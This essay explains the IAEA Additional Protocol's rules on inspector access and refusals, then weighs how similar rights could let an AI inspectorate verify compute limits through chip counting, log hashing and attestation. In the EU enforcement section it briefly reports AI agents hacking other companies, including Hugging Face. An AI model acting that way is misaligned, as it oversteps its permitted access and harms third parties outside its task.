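A small quantities protocol suspends most safeguards procedures in a state with little or no nuclear material. The Agency no longer draws conclusions for states that keep the original 1974 version, because that version bars inspectors from checking whether the state still qualifies.

The states in the second row have accepted the same obligations as those in the first, but the Agency has not yet finished looking for undeclared work in them. This does not imply suspicion. The number of states with the broader conclusion has risen slowly, from 69 for 2019 to 75 for 2024. The EU also gives 75 for 2025, with 63 states still under evaluation.

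A state can also lose the broader conclusion, which depends on what the Agency could check, regardless of who was responsible for any obstacle. Libya had it for 2018 but not for 2019. Ukraine has lost it because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared. The EU attributes this to conditions outside Ukraine's control and praises its cooperation.

### What the annual reports record about access

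The Director General presents these conclusions to the Board in a yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. The Agency publishes the opening part, and the rest is for governments. A law blog has posted the full text of the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), which gives a rare view of everyday problems with access:

- Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared facilities. The states maintained that these areas held no nuclear material, and the Agency wanted to confirm it.
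- Five other states did not provide timely access, or the equipment and services that inspectors needed.
- About a tenth of states caused problems over visas, and about a fifth restricted or delayed the designation of inspectors.
- The Agency had to make an extra effort to obtain clarification or support from 21 states.

The passage on access does not name these states, so other governments could not use it to put pressure on them. One of the three disputes over closed areas ended that year, and the Agency reported significant progress on the other two. In the five states that were late, inspectors had to do additional work to meet their technical objectives. The Agency found nothing in any of these cases that it considered a proliferation concern.

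The public statement for 2023 again lists access as an area of difficulty. It gives several causes, including national authorities that lack legal powers or are not independent of the plants they oversee. The Agency tries to resolve such problems through cooperation, and it still drew its conclusions for that year. But for 2025, according to the EU, the Agency could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

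Most of these problems probably concern ordinary inspections, which are far more common than complementary access. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in one period around 2022 the Agency made 2,262 inspections, 676 design checks and 140 complementary access visits, so complementary access accounted for fewer than one visit in twenty.

### The route after a refusal

The Protocol contains no penalties and no procedure for dealing with a refusal. Article 1 fills the gap by applying the relevant provisions of the safeguards agreement, which offers several steps:

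| Step | Paragraph of INFCIRC/153 | Who can start it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 20 | Either side | Agreement on access or a substitute |
| Discussion by the Board | 21 | The state | The Board's view, after hearing the state |
| Arbitration | 22 | Either side | A ruling that binds both |
| Call for urgent action | 18 | The Board, on a report by the Director General | A demand that the state act without delay |
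| Finding that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred | 19 | The Board, on information from the Director General | Referral to the UN Security Council and other measures |

None of these steps suspends the state's duty to give access, and the Board can demand action under paragraph 18 even if arbitration has begun. Complementary access is stronger in this respect than a special inspection, for which the state must consent to any additional access under the older agreement.

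Paragraph 76 recognises "unusual circumstances", such as an accident at a plant, that force a state to limit access for some time. The state and the Agency must then promptly arrange another way for the Agency to do its work, and the Director General must report the arrangement to the Board. The provision does not excuse a state that simply objects to a visit.

If arbitration did suspend the duty to give access, a state could use it to gain months. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a chairman. If a side has not named its arbitrator after 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not elected a chairman after another 30, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill the place. The tribunal could take two months or more to form, while the original notice period was 24 hours. Nobody appears to have taken a dispute over access to such a tribunal.

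Under paragraph 19, the Board can make a finding against a state if the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, without having to show that the state diverted anything. The Board must first consider how much assurance safeguards have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot challenge the finding before an arbitral tribunal.

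The Board may then report the state to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Under the Agency's Statute, the Board can also cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material, and the Agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members.

Paragraphs 18 and 19 concern nuclear material, which makes them harder to apply to some places covered by the Protocol. The connection is obvious if a state refuses access to a uranium store, but a factory that makes centrifuge parts may hold no nuclear material. The Director General would have to argue that, without seeing the factory's records, the Agency cannot tell whether the parts are going to a secret enrichment plant. The Board would probably accept this if other evidence pointed the same way, but the state's allies on the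 Board would have grounds to object.

### Syria's refusal

After the visit to Dair Alzour in June 2008, Syria kept inspectors away from the bombed site and from other places the Agency thought might be connected to it. The dispute arose under the safeguards agreement, but the Agency would have followed the same procedure under the Protocol.

After three years of reports from the Director General, the Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. It referred the matter to the Security Council and called on Syria to provide access to "all information, sites, material and persons" necessary to settle it. The Council discussed the case privately in July and took no action. Russia and China, which can veto Council decisions, had voted against the referral.

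The Agency repeated its calls for cooperation in 2019 but received no response, and the Director General wrote to Syria again in August 2023. For both years the Agency still concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It could do so because the conclusion did not cover the destroyed building, which the Agency thought was very likely an undeclared reactor.

In 2024 Syria let inspectors take samples at three places thought to be connected with Dair Alzour. In September 2025 the Director General reported that samples from one of them contained particles of processed natural uranium. By then the Assad government had fallen. The new authorities had let inspectors return to the place and promised full transparency, but could not explain the particles. The Board's demand had helped to keep the question open for 13 years, but political change in Syria probably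 did more to secure access.

### Whether a refusal costs the state anything

The Syrian case supports the claim that the effectiveness of a right of access depends on the Board's willingness to act. The Agency has no police to enforce access, and the Board's 35 members are governments with their own alliances. Referring a state to the Security Council achieves little if a permanent member protects it.

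Inspectors may not get in even when the Board is willing to act. *IAEA's Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (Soldier of the Pen, 2025), a blog post quoting the Agency, reports that the Board adopted two resolutions in 2024 that called action by Iran "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18. Stephanie Liechtenstein reported for the Associated Press in June 2026 that inspectors still could not visit the Iranian facilities damaged in the previous year's war (*UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*).

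Defenders of the system argue that a refusal is evidence against the state. Paragraph 19 gives this argument some legal force, since the Board can act when the Agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has not been diverted. But a refusal is weaker evidence if innocent states often refuse too.

Suppose that one state in a hundred is hiding nuclear work, and that half of such states would refuse a particular request. If 2% of honest states would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of hidden work from 1% to about 20%. If 20% of honest states would refuse, the probability rises only to about 2.5%. The three states that closed off parts of their facilities in 2019 show that a restriction need not mean a secret weapons programme.

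If a visit is refused because a court upheld a factory owner's objection, the Agency learns little about the government. It learns more if the government closes one of its own buildings and rejects every offer of managed access. A state that only wanted to protect a trade secret could have covered the equipment and let the inspectors in, so the rejection removes one of the most plausible innocent explanations.

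Other governments can respond to a refusal without waiting for the Board. For example, they can stop selling nuclear fuel or equipment to the state, or look more closely at its purchases abroad. The state also risks losing the broader conclusion, and with it the lighter inspections. These consequences give most governments good reason to cooperate. They are much less likely to deter a government with a secret weapons plant, because it would rather be suspected than have inspectors find the plant.

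### Leaving the Protocol

A state can also stop applying the Protocol altogether. Article 17 lets a government apply it provisionally before it enters into force, and a government that does so can stop much more easily than one already bound by the treaty. Iran began applying its Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped on 23 February 2021.

The model text has no provision for withdrawing from the Protocol once it is in force. The safeguards agreement lasts for as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and under Article 1 the Protocol presumably does too. To end both lawfully, a state would have to leave the NPT. That requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision.

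## Which of these rights an AI inspectorate could use

Some researchers want an international agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems, and most of them expect it to need inspectors. Their proposals focus on training, in which thousands of specialised chips in a data centre work together for weeks or months to produce an AI model. Inspectors can find and count chips, so the proposals give chips the role that uranium and plutonium have in nuclear safeguards. Training is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

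### What researchers have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Seven would put inspectors in data centres. Six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because someone suspects a violation there.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

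The draft provides for continuous checks of declared facilities by inspectors, cameras and sensors, so advance notice would rarely be an issue there. At a suspected site, the state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a request for inspection. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. To protect secrets, inspectors would pass on only information relevant to the treaty, and sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

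Other proposals rely less on entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification. Three use technology (security features in chips, network taps and sensors), and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). The layers would cover only operations that use thousands of chips for months, and the methods would keep models, data and code confidential. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds audits of computing logs and of the chip supply chain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a body similar to the IAEA that relies mainly on chips that can certify how their owners use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out an earlier plan for an International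 AI Agency in five phases. Trial audits and inspections of data centres come last, after work on testing models, developing safeguards and monitoring compliance.

### Challenge inspections as a rival model

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, not on the Additional Protocol. Under the Convention, any member state that suspects a violation can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends the team, and the inspected state may manage access but not refuse the inspection. Under the Protocol, the IAEA's own staff choose the place and need not accuse anyone of a violation.

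| | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The IAEA Secretariat | Any member state | A member state or the Executive Council |
| Who can stop it beforehand | Nobody | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | Any member of the Executive Council |
| Time to entry | 24 hours, or two on a site already under inspection | Up to about five days after the minimum notice | 24 hours |
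| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 per state |

No government appears to have ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. A demand is a public accusation, and the accused state can respond with one of its own. Complementary access is routine by comparison. An AI inspectorate that could only carry out challenge inspections might therefore have a strong right that governments never use.

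The draft treaty also makes inspections easier to block than the Convention it is modelled on. Its council must approve an inspection by consensus, whereas the Convention's Executive Council can block one only by a large majority. The draft's council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto inspections on its own territory unless the council's rules barred members from voting on their own cases.

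### Purpose and place

The IAEA visits sites to check for undeclared nuclear material and activities. An AI inspectorate would naturally check for undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues divide verification much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would check that declared uses of chips are what the operator claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

The Protocol's division of purposes would also work for AI. Inspectors could visit declared data centres selectively, without having to doubt the declaration, but would need a question or inconsistency to go anywhere else. Suppose exporters report shipping 12,000 chips to a state whose register lists 9,000. Inspectors could ask about the missing 3,000 as they would about rotor tubes that no declared enrichment plant needs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours,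 to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 3,000 missing chips were H100s working together at the same efficiency, they could reach it in four days.

However, an AI inspectorate would start with much less complete information. Undeclared plutonium is suspicious in itself, while AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that companies have bought for years without reporting them to any international body. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large facilities.

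The right to enter "any location" would be easy to carry over as legal text, but inspectors would have trouble knowing where to go. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. At the same ratio, a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, not much more than two home chargers for electric cars. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal data centres under water, but it is unclear whether anyone could build enough computing power there to train a leading model.

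Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. They point out that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres. An inspector in an enrichment plant can see from the pipes which machines work together, but chips in different cities can work together over a network, so a visit to one building may reveal only a harmless-looking part of a forbidden run.

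### Notice when the evidence is data

The Protocol's two-hour notice period works fairly well for heavy equipment, and it would work for large clusters too. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips weigh more than 160 tonnes before cables and cooling. Nobody can remove them in two hours, or replace them convincingly in 24 hours. But a cluster at the draft treaty's threshold of 16 chips would fit in a van, so it could be moved before inspectors arrived.

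Evidence of what the chips were doing is far easier to destroy. An operator can stop a program in seconds and delete or alter many records well within two hours. Uranium particles survive most cleaning, but inspectors may be unable to recover deleted data. Searching vehicles at the gate, as the draft treaty allows, would not stop anyone from deleting files inside the building or sending them out over the network.

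A forbidden training run could also be over before inspectors arrive. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 24 hours' notice, an operator who had already started could nearly finish the run and send the model elsewhere.

Shortening the notice to ten minutes would help only a little, since staff could still delete files in that time. Collecting the evidence before anyone announces a visit would work better. An operator could, for example, send the inspectorate a daily "hash" of its logs, a short string computed from the logs that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could then check the logs against the hashes to detect deletions or changes. This would not catch entries that were false when the operator first recorded them.

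Short notice would still help inspectors compare the declaration with the building. An AI inspectorate with permanent staff in a data centre could apply the two-hour rule to locked rooms next door. Under the draft treaty, states would also be expected to keep declared clusters accessible, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

### Counting chips and checking buildings

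Several of the activities in Article 6 of the Protocol have close counterparts in AI inspection. Inspectors could walk through a data centre, compare its rooms with the floor plan, and ask why a building with 9,000 declared chips has electricity and cooling for 30,000. They could put seals on racks that the operator had switched off. Scher and Thiergart think that visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras could begin immediately if states gave access.

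Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose a register lists 20,000 chips by serial number and the operator has secretly moved 200 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the register, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would also need to check that the chips work, since a state could leave broken or dummy ones in the racks, and to visit the state's other data centres at about the same time, in case the operator moves chips between them.

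The Additional Protocol gives inspectors no right to interviews, although Scher and colleagues cite complementary access as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention does grant that right, so it is the better precedent. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple to set up but uncertain in effect, because they depend on whether interviewees can lie undetected.

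### Substitutes for the swipe sample

Environmental sampling has no close counterpart in AI inspections. A swipe from a duct can reveal unmonitored enrichment years later, but a finished computation may leave no physical trace in the building. The chips overwrite their working memory with the next job, and the operator can move or delete the trained model file. Researchers have therefore proposed ways of recording computations as they run.

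The most direct check is to compare the chip-hours used by the operator's declared jobs with the chip-hours available. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. About 280,000 are enough for a run at the draft treaty's limit, so a gap of 4% could hide one. Ordinary idle time and faults could easily cause a gap of that size, so inspectors would need good evidence that idle chips were really idle.

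Power measurements can supply some of that evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, rates power measurements as deployable now for coarse detection. But on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and no published study has measured their false alarm rate. Software that combines power data with other signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

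To check what a declared job was, inspectors could have part of it rerun and see whether the results match. The inspected state would have to hand over its code and data, so both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording timestamped hashes of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. On request, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The method resembles monitoring the pipes of an enrichment plant. It would miss data that entered another way, such as on a disk someone carried in, so inspectors would still have to look for extra connections.

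In hardware attestation, a chip reports what it is running or where it is, and signs each report with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could forge the reports. Ansari finds that chips such as the H100 already count their own operations, but their makers designed the counters for finding faults, and an operator may be able to tamper with them.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
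|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Could start immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now, but Ansari notes that they miss privately run data centres |
| Power measurements | A large cluster is running | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| Running declared jobs again | The operator described the job truthfully | Needs data centres that both sides trust |
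| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | How much computing a chip has done | 18 months to four years of development, then about four more to spread widely |

A treaty between rivals would most need the least mature methods. Baker and colleagues similarly expect states to be able to circumvent the devices inside and outside chips until researchers make substantial progress, and regard whistleblower programmes as closer to ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on people on site. Scher and Thiergart also argue, more hopefully, that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

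### Model weights and customer data

A data centre operator would want to keep model weights and customer data from inspectors. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Customer data belongs to people and firms who have no part in the inspection, such as hospital patients or a bank.

Two of the Protocol's three grounds for managed access would suit AI inspections fairly well. Weights and customer files are commercially sensitive, and the weights of a dangerous model are also proliferation-sensitive, like a centrifuge design. But a thief could use stolen weights without the years of engineering that a stolen centrifuge design still requires. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An AI inspectorate would therefore have good reason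 to forbid inspectors to bring any device that can store data.

Many of the IAEA's techniques would work for counting chips. Staff could switch off screens, lead inspectors along an agreed route and let them read serial numbers without touching a keyboard. Finding out what the chips are doing would be harder. Inspectors at a centrifuge plant can leave the machines covered because diverted or undeclared uranium has to pass through cylinders and pipes outside them. Measuring the electricity entering a data centre and the heat leaving it shows roughly how much computing took place, but little about its purpose.

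The obvious solution is an instrument that gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed mode that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Both sides could approve a checking program in advance, and inspectors would see whether the job had passed. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Belfield describes a simpler check, in which auditors send coded challenges to random chips and learn from the replies only whether each chip is busy.

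The draft treaty protects information less carefully after it leaves the inspected site. Its technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, without filtering, whereas the IAEA may not share a state's specific information so freely. A company in a third country would be right to worry that the governments of its two strongest competitors would see its information. The draft is also more generous than Article 7 in giving special treatment to facilities that matter for national security, a ground that Article 7 does not include. A military data centre might therefore receive weaker checks than a commercial one, although the draft still requires operators to switch off chips if verification cannot provide enough assurance.

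### What inspectors may enter in December 2026

No international body has a right to enter a data centre to check compliance with rules on AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which governments began signing in September 2024, relies on states to report on their own conduct. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Ansari notes that it does so by agreement with developers, without a statutory power. He also finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training and had no independent technical means of checking them.

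Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

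These powers give the Commission access to the model, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models include no right to enter company premises. Commission officials have long been able to search company offices in competition cases. They may also be able to inspect some AI companies on site by an indirect route. For AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, the Act as adopted in 2024 gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, which in EU product law include unannounced on-site inspections. The Commission does not appear to have used those powers against an AI company.

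The first test of enforcement is under way. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open within the month.

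The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin notes that lawyers dispute whether this exemption covers the incidents. The Additional Protocol has no comparable gap, because its declarations cover research too. An AI inspectorate that could act only after a model's release would miss training, which most of the treaty proposals aim to control.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

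Many scholars think an "IAEA for AI" is the wrong idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the common objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, largely in private hands, and it changes faster than treaties do. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and governments disagree about the danger in a way they did not after Hiroshima.

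*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises the more technical objection that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat.

That 2026 paper gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads, but no comparable instrument can show that an AI model is safe.

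*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector must be as capable as the inspected party to verify capabilities, but not to verify something physical. Anyone with a scale can weigh a uranium cylinder, but an inspector judging what a model could do may need experts and tools as good as its developer's.

The usual reply is that inspectors should check the chips, not the model. Hatz cites work arguing that if inspectors concentrate on hardware, verifying an AI agreement may be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. It helps that chip production is more concentrated. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps of chip production. Ansari adds that AI hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's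 seals. Hatz also argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear methods will not work for AI.

The reply is convincing for entry, counting and the tracking of new chips, but weaker on how much computing should count as significant. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as significant in 2050 as they were in 1970, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed falls, finding hidden clusters is the first part of verification to become unworkable. Scher and colleagues would slow the fall by banning research that makes training more efficient. This would demand much more of states than the Additional Protocol does, which requires them to declare nuclear research but not to stop it.
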